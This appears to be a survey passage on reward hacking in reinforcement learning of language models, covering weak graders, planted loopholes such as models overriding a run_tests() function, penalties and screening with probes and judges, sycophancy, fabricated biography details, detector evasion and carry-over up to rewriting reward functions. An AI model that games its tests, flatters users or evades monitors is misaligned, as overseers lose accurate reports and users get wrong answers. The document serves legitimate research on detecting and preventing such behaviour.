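The weak tests inflated the reward. The arm trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward during training, although its programs were barely worse. About 50.0% of its attempts passed both sets of tests, while 50.4% of the repaired arm's attempts passed the extra tests. A developer who judged the model by its training score would have overestimated its ability by several points.

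Zhang interprets the false positives as *selection*, meaning that the weak tests let through errors the model was already making and that training did not teach it new ones. Part of the evidence is that the share of false positives changed little during training. They made up about 15% of the accepted programs that Zhang sampled before training, and their share of the reward was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. That share also stayed flat in the Llama runs and fell slightly in the DeepSeek runs. These results are close to what selection predicts.

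The errors also seem to predate training. Zhang sampled programs from the three untrained models on the tasks with the most persistent false positives, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training for 9 of the 11 persistent sources of false positives when averaged across the three model families, and for 7 when the programs from all three were pooled. The wrong programs also didn't converge on a single trick. On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 verified-wrong programs were different, and a search for known signs of deliberate hacking found none.

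The reward still put some pressure on the model to write wrong code. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so all of GRPO's positive advantage went to programs that failed the stricter tests. On tasks where all the accepted samples had been false positives before training, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained any correct solution. The overall share stayed flat in these runs anyway, but the reward does not guarantee that.

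More training might have changed the outcome, so Zhang preregistered a longer test. The DeepSeek and Llama models trained for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm, and neither met any of the criteria for growth. The DeepSeek result is informative because the test had an 80% chance of detecting growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps in the share of groups whose only passes were false positives. The Llama result is much weaker evidence because the test had a roughly 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. Both models again trained on the same 250 short tasks, so this test has not been run on larger models or longer tasks.

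### Exploits that grow during training

Other experiments with the same basic design found that a weak grader did change what the model learned. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and which ones go east, and the model has to give a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The weak grader checks only that the answer assigns the right direction to each train, so the model can earn full reward by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

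The repaired grader renames the trains and cars before checking the answer. A rule about red cars still works after the names change, but a list of names fails. The renaming closes the loophole without requiring the rule to take any particular form.

Helff and colleagues trained one copy of the model against each grader for about 500 steps and scored both copies with both graders. For the copy trained against the weak grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The weak grader's score then kept climbing while the better grader's leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained against the better grader, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The gap measures how much reward came from shortcuts, not how much reasoning ability the model lost. With only one run per grader, the exact step at which the shortcut appeared could be due to chance.

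Released models give some further evidence that longer training matters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took no such shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, while its successor, Olmo 3.1, took 13 after more reinforcement learning. That is a small number, and these models were not trained on a matched pair of graders.

Exploitation also grew when the weak grader was a language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A *rubric* lists what a good answer should contain, and the grader marks each criterion as met ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). With weights $w_k$, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

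$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

One arm used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, with the same rubrics and training settings. On medical answers, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation by calculating the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three panel members rejected.

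Under the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the weak-grader medical run was repeated with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, the share rose by roughly 25 points, about the same as with the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger models had no matching run with the better grader, so these results show that exploitation persists at those sizes but not how much repairing the grader would reduce it.

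### When the answers get worse

The gap between graders can grow even while the model's answers improve, so a growing gap doesn't show that the answers are getting worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the medical runs with HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained under the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The model trained under the better grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

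The final difference is about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but some of that comes from training the weak-grader model for too long. At each run's best checkpoint, the difference is less than 3 points. A developer using the weak grader would have had trouble choosing that run's best checkpoint, because the training reward kept rising after the HealthBench score had begun to fall. Each arm had only one seed, so chance could account for some of the difference.

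*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with no uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. The model must explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features matter for each.

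The exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the answer covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Small deductions apply for long answers and wrong decisions. One of the weak graders checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it does not penalize irrelevant ones. In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The answer's precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its exact score is about 0.55, but the weak grader would give it full marks.

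A 4-billion-parameter model started at 0.731 on the exact measure. After 150 steps of training on the exact reward, two seeds averaged 0.871. After 150 steps under the weak grader, two seeds ended at 0.667 and 0.639, an average of 0.653. The run that ended at 0.667 scored 0.940 on the weak grader. Of the 0.218 difference between the two averages, 0.140 is improvement the model missed and 0.078 is a decline from its starting score. Without the exact-reward runs as a control, a before-and-after test would have shown only the decline.

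Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in different software, with two model families and several training settings, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Training against the weak grader gave worse results than training against the exact one in all ten comparisons, and the difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half the original figure. Seven of the ten differences exceeded two standard errors. Numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters did not explain the smaller effect.

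The weak grader seemed to do more harm when the model started out more skilled. More preliminary training raised Phi-3.5-mini's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the score lost by using the weak grader then rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. A null result with a weak starting model may therefore be little evidence about a better one.

### Which grader errors matter

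Some flawed graders did almost no harm in the same experiments. Training against a grader that used outdated access rules produced models that scored 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as training on the exact reward. Training against a language model grader produced a model that scored 0.865. These graders often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better answers above worse ones, and GRPO relies mostly on that ranking when it compares attempts at the same task.

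Arunkumar and colleagues capture this with *selection error*, the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting as half. They found that the damage from a grader roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the attempts received different rewards. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that tended to score too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Both constants were much smaller in the replication, at 0.565 and 0.175, but overly generous graders still did more damage for the same selection error. The formula was fitted after the original runs, so it is better as a guide to which graders are risky than as a forecast of the loss.

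The factor $u$ accounts for a different kind of failure. One grader checked only whether the answer said "allow" or "block", so it could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Almost every attempt already had the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all attempts received the same reward and the model learned nothing. The model finished at 0.714, slightly below where it started. Repairing that grader would help mainly by creating differences in reward that the model could learn from.

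Fixing one bug in a grader may leave many others. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) added checks one at a time to deliberately faulty graders. One grader, which checked *tool calls* (the structured requests a model sends to other software), accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and then checking the values passed to the tool reduced it to 187. Further checks for extra fields, duplicate fields and exact formatting reduced it to 124, 62 and finally zero.

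The order in which repairs are added can hide what each one contributes. For a math grader, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers then removed none of the 28, and comparing numbers more strictly removed them all. The contradiction check might have looked useful if Ray had added it first. These counts also depend on the mix of wrong answers that Ray generated, so they don't measure how often a model in training would produce each kind.

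Ray compared faulty and strict graders under optimization, but did not train a language model. The learner chose among ready-made answers and adjusted one number for each. With the faulty math grader, its reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of its answers were correct, compared with 91% with the strict grader. The strict grader also served as the measure of correctness, so reward and measured correctness could not diverge in the strict-grader run. The experiment shows that reward can lead a learner to concentrate on exploits that are already available, but a language model would have to find them for itself.

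Training with a much better grader can still reward the wrong goal, because a better grader fixes mistakes in applying the rubric but not mistakes in the rubric itself. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges rated overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate, because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something.

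### Explaining the disagreement

Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Zhang found inflated reward during training but little loss on new tasks, while Helff and colleagues measured the inflation itself. What differs more clearly is whether exploitation grew:

| Experiment | Model size | Training steps | Where one exploit works | Course of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
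| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 400 or 800 | Mostly one task | Present from the start, then flat or falling |
| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | About 500 | Every puzzle | Appears near step 250, then grows |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7–32 billion | 400 to 475 | Many questions | Grows, then levels off |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | About 4 billion | 150 | Every request | Appears within about 50 steps |

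The number of training steps explains little, since Zhang's longest runs had the most steps. But step count is a poor measure of how much a model changes, because settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per step also matter. Zhang's models gained about 2 points on new tasks, while the exact-reward model of Arunkumar and colleagues gained 14. If training barely changes a model, switching the grader can't change the outcome much. A stronger test would repeat Zhang's comparison with settings that substantially improve the model trained with the repaired grader.

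Model size might matter, because a larger model could find exploits that a smaller one would miss. Zhang's models are the smallest language models in the table, and nobody has run the same comparison on both a model with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and one with 4 billion or more. But larger models don't always exploit more. On the train puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts in 1,000 attempts, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 also solved far more of the hard puzzles honestly, so it needed shortcuts less often.

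The kind of loophole is the explanation that best fits the pattern. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem is usually useless on the next, but listing the trains by name or citing every feature works almost everywhere. Li and colleagues place Zhang on one side of the disagreement and Helff and colleagues on the other, and suggest that how universal the loophole is may explain it. Zhang's results fit this only partly, since the one-task errors mostly persisted instead of shrinking. The kind of loophole also affects the evaluation, because an error specific to one training task is unlikely to show up on a new task, while a general trick can.

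The model's behavior before training may also matter. Zhang's models already made the errors that earned reward, so the weak tests had an immediate effect that didn't need to grow. The train shortcut seems to have been much rarer at first. A released version of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model never used it in 1,000 puzzles, although that version had already gone through other reinforcement learning. In the access-control task, the model initially cited five or six features on average, so adding a few more was a small change.

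These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments with general exploits also used larger models and different tasks. Separating them would take runs that use one language model and one set of tasks, and vary only the number of tasks sharing a loophole. That number is easy to control with planted loopholes. For natural errors, Li and colleagues suggest starting with the attempts that Zhang released, which could show how often graders accept the model's wrong answers.

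## Closing a planted loophole, or penalizing its use

When researchers plant a loophole, they know where the flaw is, can close it completely, and can tell a hack from an honest mistake. Wong, Engels and Nanda planted the `run_tests()` loophole, which lets a program replace its own tests, and ran two rounds of experiments comparing closing it with several ways of policing its use. The first round, from December 2025, used three seeds per arm and 200 training steps, and became the paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). The second, from November 2026, used ten seeds and up to 400 steps.

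### The same training with and without the flaw

The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and here answered without reasoning first. The researchers removed the problems it already solved every time, which left 992 for training. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. A program earned a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting.

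The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define this function itself. A developer could easily make the same mistake by loading the tests before running the model's code.

A program counted as a hack if it passed its own version of `run_tests()` and failed the real tests. Some of these versions returned immediately, while others printed results without checking them or checked only the easy examples in the problem statement. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. With 256 attempts per step, that is about one every four or five steps, so training had some hacking to reinforce from the start. In every first-round run with the loophole open and no countermeasure, hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps.

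The trained models hacked 79% of the time on new problems. Another 14% of the time, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models given the same training without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, even though the loophole was open to them during the evaluation. The evaluation also changed the name of the test function, so the models that hacked had learned more than a fixed name. In the second round, all ten unpoliced runs on the standard problems turned to hacking.

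The other difference between the two arms was that the prompts in the patched arm did not mention an evaluation function. That mention can't explain the gap by itself, since the untrained model saw it and almost never hacked. But the wording does seem to matter, because when the prompt explained that the tests raise an error on failure, the trained model hacked only about 21% of the time, in a single run.

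### Penalizing hacks or discarding them

The researchers could build a perfect detector because they could run the real tests on every program. In the penalty arm, a detected hack's reward was cut by 3.0 points to 0.5, the same reward an ordinary failed program gets. A penalty of this size is no harsher than a patch, which would also turn the hack into a failure. The model trained with this penalty hacked about 0% of the time, compared with 0.9% for screening, which leaves detected hacks out of the update.

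In the second round, hacking emerged in four of the ten screened runs, even though the detector had discarded every hack. Wong and colleagues attribute this to behavior that resembles hacking but doesn't meet the definition. A program that replaces the tests and also solves the problem does not count as a hack, so the detector lets it through and it earns full reward.

The GRPO formula shows the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of eight attempts contains four hacks:

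| Attempt | Number | Push on each, with screening | Push on each, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Correct, replaces the tests | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Hack | 4 | none | −0.58 |
| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 2 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| **Total push toward replacing the tests** | | **+1.00** | **−0.58** |

Screening removes the four hacks, so the only remaining program that replaces the tests is a correct one, and training reinforces the habit of replacing them. Once the model replaces the tests on most problems, it will hack whenever its solution is wrong. In a screened run that Wong and colleagues examined, most of the attempts that survived screening had tried to replace the tests. Penalizing the four hacks instead trains the model against the habit.

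Screening is therefore a poor substitute for a patch, because it removes the reward for hacking without teaching the model that hacking fails. The theory predicts a similar difference between dropping a task and patching it. A broader detector that flagged every attempt to replace the tests would help, but it would also discard some correct programs.

### When the detector makes mistakes

To study imperfect detectors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect detector's verdicts at random. Suppose a detector misses a share $m$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, and that the model solves a share $s$ of problems when it tries. With a penalty of 3.0, the average rewards are

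$$R_{\text{hack}} = 0.5 + 3m \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3f$$

Honest work therefore gets a higher average reward than hacking only when $s > m + f$. If the detector is 90% accurate, $m$ and $f$ are both 0.1, so the model must solve more than 20% of problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that it solves about 35% when hacking usually starts, which gives average rewards of 0.8 for hacking and 1.25 for honest work. At 70% accuracy, the model would have to solve more than 60%. On a problem the model can't solve, any detector error gives hacking the higher average reward.

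In the first round, hacking became common in one of the three runs with a 90% accurate detector and a penalty, and it averaged 15% across the three. The detector missed a few hacks around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of attempts were hacks. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would have cut the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below that of an ordinary failure. It would also have increased the penalty on honest attempts that the detector flagged by mistake.

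That was the only penalized run in the first round to exceed 20% hacking, so the 70% detector did better than the 90% one, contrary to the arithmetic. With three seeds, this could easily be luck. With ten seeds, more accurate detectors of this kind led to less hacking, as expected.

Penalties suppressed hacking better than screening, but they harmed coding ability more. At the same detector accuracy, screened models scored 2.3 points higher on coding (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). GRPO gives one reward to the whole program, so a false alarm under a penalty discourages everything in it, including good code. Under screening, a false alarm only removes the attempt from training. However, in one failed run, screening discarded more than half of the attempts, and the few hacks it missed dominated what the model learned.

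Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. When Wong and colleagues changed the training set so that the model initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, six of ten runs began hacking instead of all ten. This may be because GRPO reinforces a rare hack less when more attempts already succeed. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.0 if half the attempts in a group succeed, compared with 2.0 if a fifth do. Extending these runs to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

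### Detectors that know what to look for

Realistic detectors don't make their errors at random. In the first round, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on examples of hacking from this loophole and two similar ones. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet the model didn't start hacking in any of the runs that used it for penalties. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking, in which case the penalties would also have discouraged the habit of replacing the tests. When they used the probe for screening, the model started hacking in one run in three.

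The other kind was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each program and decided whether it was a hack. Its instructions gave overwriting the evaluation function as an example of a hack. During training it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy was only about 50% because it also flagged so many legitimate programs. Penalizing the programs it flagged still kept hacking low, which one would not have predicted from the simple reward comparison. Screening failed in two of three runs. Penalties and screening both noticeably reduced how much the model learned about coding.

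In the second round, the standard detectors had no description of the specific loophole. The probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, received only a general description of reward hacking. In most runs penalized by either detector, the model began reward hacking. Coding ability ended slightly below its starting level with the probe and only slightly above it with the judge. Models trained with a more capable judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge. In some runs, models learned to exploit flaws in the detectors.

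Training also ran twice as long in the second round, so the detectors' lack of specific information may not explain the whole difference. The first-round detectors were given information that a developer often lacks. A developer who can describe the exact hack to a judge usually knows enough to try patching the task instead.

Penalizing one hack may lead a model to use another. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on *Countdown-Code*, where the model must solve an arithmetic puzzle and return both its solution and the function that tests it. Their detector caught only one hack, which was replacing the test function with one that always passes. A penalty eliminated that hack, but the model then removed a constraint from the test function on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little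 difference. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties fail like this, so the result does not show how common the problem is. But a patch that closes only one of several loopholes could fail in the same way.

Countermeasures against exploiting a loophole may do little harm when a task has no loophole. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested several countermeasures, including a penalty based on a language-model judge, in a coding environment where models could rewrite the tests. In a version of the environment without the loophole, none of the countermeasures measurably affected coding ability.

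### Why penalized runs beat the patched baseline

In the first round, models trained with the perfect detector solved more new problems than the patched models, whether the researchers used penalties or screening. This was surprising, since one would expect the patched models to do at least as well. The researchers suggested that the patched models might still have been writing their own evaluation functions, under names that would be hard to search for. Alternatively, hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning.

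One problem with the second explanation is that a patched grader gives a hack the same 0.5 points as the penalty does, so it should discourage hacking about as strongly. Another possible explanation is the difference in prompts, since only the penalized and screened models were trained on prompts that mentioned the evaluation function.

The result may also not hold for new runs. The statistical test averaged each problem's scores over the three seeds and compared the arms across 113 test problems. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that these particular models differ on problems of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what another three training runs would produce. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* makes the more modest claim that the best countermeasures performed comparably to the patched baseline. After the second round, Wong and colleagues concluded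 that no countermeasure fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring does not replace careful environment design.

### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the loophole and its reward in place. During training, the developer adds an instruction that the hack is acceptable or even wanted, then removes it afterward, hoping the model learns to hack only when told to. In the first round, the instructions ranged from a statement that passing the evaluation was the sole objective to a full explanation of the loophole.

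Without the instruction, some trained models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost every time. The most protective instruction combined the statement about passing the evaluation with the explanation of the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. One run never learned to hack during training, so its later behavior is not evidence that inoculation works.

*Countdown-Code* found that inoculation and related prompts were faster than penalties at bringing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's hacking rate below 20%. But penalties preserved more of the model's ability to solve the real task, and larger penalties suppressed hacking better than smaller ones. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced but did not eliminate hacking in Qwen3-8B.

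With inoculation, the model still practices the hack and earns reward for it, so the comparison measures whether the behavior carries over when the instruction is removed, whereas a patch shows what training would have produced without the loophole.

### Sycophancy and invented facts

Wong and colleagues also planted loopholes in non-coding tasks. In a medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. For example, a patient might ask whether smoking strengthens the gums. The model earns 1.0 for an answer consistent with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient.

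A model that always answered correctly would earn the most reward. One that always agreed with the patient would average about 0.75, earning 1.0 when the patient was right and 0.5 when the patient was wrong. Always agreeing therefore beats honest answering for a model that usually gets the question wrong, and this model started at about 25% accuracy on the training questions. It learned to agree more often and to use flattering phrases that did not directly raise its reward.

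The standard probe did not reduce this sycophancy, and the standard judge reduced it only partly. Improved versions lowered it to the level of the patched runs, by 22.4 points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge. The loophole's effect was therefore about 23 points, much smaller than in the coding task. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the improved probe but did not fall with the improved judge, so the judge comes closest to being an exception to the authors' conclusion about performance. The improved runs also used easier questions, so they changed the training tasks as well as the detector. The probe was sensitive, but in a separate test it also wrongly flagged 48% of the answers that were not sycophantic.

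The third task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a well-known person. The reward combined scores for detail (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of those claims that a Wikipedia extract supports) and writing quality. The loophole consisted of counting detail twice, and the patch counted it once:

| Average score on test biographies | Before training | Patched | Loophole open | Loophole open, best judge penalty |
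|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

With the loophole open, the model filled its paragraphs with precise dates, names and awards, most of them unsupported. The best judge penalty cut hacking by 86.2 points, which the authors treat as full suppression, while the best probe cut it by only 9. But the judge-penalized models scored 0.32 on correctness, compared with 0.49 for the patched models. The authors count a biography as a hack only if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness is below 0.20, so a model can stop hacking by this definition and still be less accurate than one trained on the repaired reward.

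### When the model does not find the loophole

These comparisons depend on the model hacking when the loophole is open. EleutherAI wanted to know how much less models would hack if it removed the easy opportunities and left the difficult ones. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed grader, and EleutherAI used a secure grader for comparison. But the Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, barely learned to hack.

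The researchers tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. In one typical run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that gap came from weak tests that passed honest but buggy programs. Asking the models to look for exploits helped, but the researchers thought this was too different from ordinary training.

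Wong and colleagues had no such trouble with a smaller model from the same family, possibly because replacing `run_tests()` works on every problem. Each of 26 evenly spread exploits would work on only about 4% of problems, and in the simplified theory of Li and colleagues, an exploit that works on so few prompts would usually die out. Nobody has tested this explanation on EleutherAI's tasks, and some of the exploits in those tasks were also hard to find.

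EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models are slow to develop a general tendency to hack. In its fine-tuning tests on unfamiliar exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time when asked to hack. Without being asked, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so the models differed more in their tendency to hack than in their ability. By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

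Even a loophole that models often find can produce a misleading null result. On the easier LeetCode problems, the model never turned to hacking in four of ten runs with the loophole open. If that rate is typical, an experiment with one run per arm would have a 40% chance of finding no effect from the patch, and one with three runs per arm about a 6% chance.

Before training both arms, researchers could estimate how likely the model is to find an exploit, which takes less compute than training both arms. In later work, EleutherAI developed a way to sample exploits while they are still rare, by starting the model off with reasoning that leads toward them. Early in training, the method underestimated the exploit rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate would not justify skipping the experiment.

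## Gameable tasks in sequence, and loopholes closed late

A patch that stays in place for a whole run shows what the loophole did overall, but not when it did it. Timing matters because a harmless-looking loophole early in training might prepare a model to exploit a worse one later. Researchers can study this with a *curriculum* of gameable tasks, which first rewards mild gaming, such as flattering a user, and later offers more serious options, up to reward tampering. In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on such a curriculum, and according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under 1% of trials, without ever having trained on that, and retraining did not eliminate the behavior. (Yudelson and Ivanov also used a curriculum, but to encourage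 their Kimi and GPT-OSS models to explore.)

### What a sequence can prove

Suppose a model trained on a sequence of tasks ends up editing its own tests. The early tasks may have taught it to work out what the grader rewards, or the later tasks alone may have been enough to teach it this behavior. The finished model looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to rerun the sequence without an early stage's loophole to show that the stage contributed.

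With two stages, this takes four arms. Say the early stage rewards agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, and the late stage consists of coding tasks in which the model can edit the tests. The outcome is how often the finished model edits the tests on new coding tasks. All of the numbers here are invented:

| Arm | Sycophancy loophole | Test-editing loophole | Finished model edits tests |
|---|---|---|---|
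| Full sequence | Open | Open | 40% |
| Early stage patched | Closed | Open | 10% |
| Late stage patched | Open | Closed | 6% |
| All patched | Closed | Closed | 1% |

In the arm with only the late stage patched, the model never earned reward for editing tests. The rise from 1% to 6% is therefore *carry-over* from sycophancy. In the arm with only the early stage patched, the rise from 1% to 10% is direct learning. Those effects add up to 14 points, yet opening both loopholes adds 39:

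$$\underbrace{40 - 1}_{\text{both loopholes}} = \underbrace{(6 - 1)}_{\text{carry-over}} + \underbrace{(10 - 1)}_{\text{direct learning}} + \underbrace{25}_{\text{combination}}$$

The combined effect can be large because reinforcement learning only rewards hacks that the model tries. If the model tries to edit tests in 0.1% of attempts at the start of the coding stage, a group of eight attempts has a $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, chance of containing at least one such hack. If sycophancy training has raised that rate to 5%, the chance is about 34%, and training starts reinforcing the hack much sooner.

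This also means that the blame can't be divided between the stages. Patching only the early stage removes 30 of the 39 points, and patching only the late stage removes 34. Those two figures are the ones to compare for a developer who can patch only one stage. The 5 points of carry-over are the relevant figure for whether sycophancy spreads to coding by itself, but they may understate the effect, since patched coding tasks discourage test editing whenever the model tries it. Testing the model at the end of the early stage avoids this problem.

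The four arms take less compute than four full runs, because the researcher needs only two versions of the early stage and can branch from the final checkpoint of each. To show that the order of the tasks matters, the researcher would need another arm with the same tasks shuffled together.

### Carry-over between tasks

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn et al., 2024) was an early test of whether reward hacking learned on some tasks carries over to others. The researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice questions with flawed scoring. The four training sets allowed familiar kinds of gaming, such as sycophancy, while the four test sets allowed more serious kinds, such as choosing actions that affect the world. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave five answers to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring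 one. Its hacking rate on the test sets rose 2.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points across the sets.

That is a before-and-after comparison. In separate experiments with better controls, the researchers trained the model on either hacking or harmless answers, or gave it those answers as examples in the prompt. The hacking answers led to 1.3 to 2 times as much hacking on new tasks as the best baseline. In most settings the harmless answers also increased hacking compared with no added data, so the before-and-after figure probably overstates how much hacking carries over to new tasks.

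The closest match to the sycophancy stage above is an experiment that trained one copy of the model on its own sycophantic answers to a set of questions, and another on its unfiltered answers. The sycophantic copy hacked more than the other on every other set except the two least like the training questions, which involved selecting code and sorting email, so mild gaming carried over only to fairly similar tasks. At least half of the training questions in all these experiments were hackable, far more than one would expect in ordinary training.

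*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports carry-over in both directions between less similar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised its gaming of coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the researchers also rewarded the model for evading a classifier meant to detect exploits, so some of what carried over may have been a habit of evasion, which a model would not learn from an ordinary loophole.

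In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models hacked new environments in novel ways and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. *Countdown-Code* notes that most of the demonstrations were deliberately chosen examples of hacking. The study is therefore good evidence that hacking learned in training can carry over, but only weak evidence about how often a few flawed tasks would cause this.

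Released models, by contrast, had realistic training, but nobody controlled the loopholes in it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed the test tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest. Most of these models had trained on math and coding problems, so the pattern is consistent with gaming learned from flawed coding tasks and carried over to the tests. The explanation could also be simpler, with some of the earlier models not capable enough to reach the point where they could cheat. Separating the two explanations would take a no-hack baseline.

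*Countdown-Code* does have an arm that changes the reward, by penalizing hacks on its arithmetic puzzles. After training models on the puzzles, the researchers tested them on ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after all the training. With the penalties, it was as low as 15%. Penalizing hacks on the puzzles therefore reduced hacking on the programming problems by up to 23 percentage points, although some of that reduction may come from actively training the model against hacking.

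The model replaced the test function on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. It may have learned a general inclination to satisfy the tests by any means. But the HumanEval prompts had the same two-file format as the puzzles and included a statement that only the tests would count, so the habit only had to generalize to a fairly similar task.

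### An early stage with 1% hacking

*Countdown-Code* also contains an ablation of an early stage, though the early stage consisted of demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) turned out to be hacks. The models then went through reinforcement learning with the loophole open. For Qwen2.5-7B, there are three versions of the early stage to compare:

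| Early stage | Hacking after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | Little or none |
| Demonstrations, 1.2% of them hacks | 96% |
| The same demonstrations without the hacks | Near zero |

The model trained on the cleaned demonstrations also solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the highest share of any treatment in the comparison.

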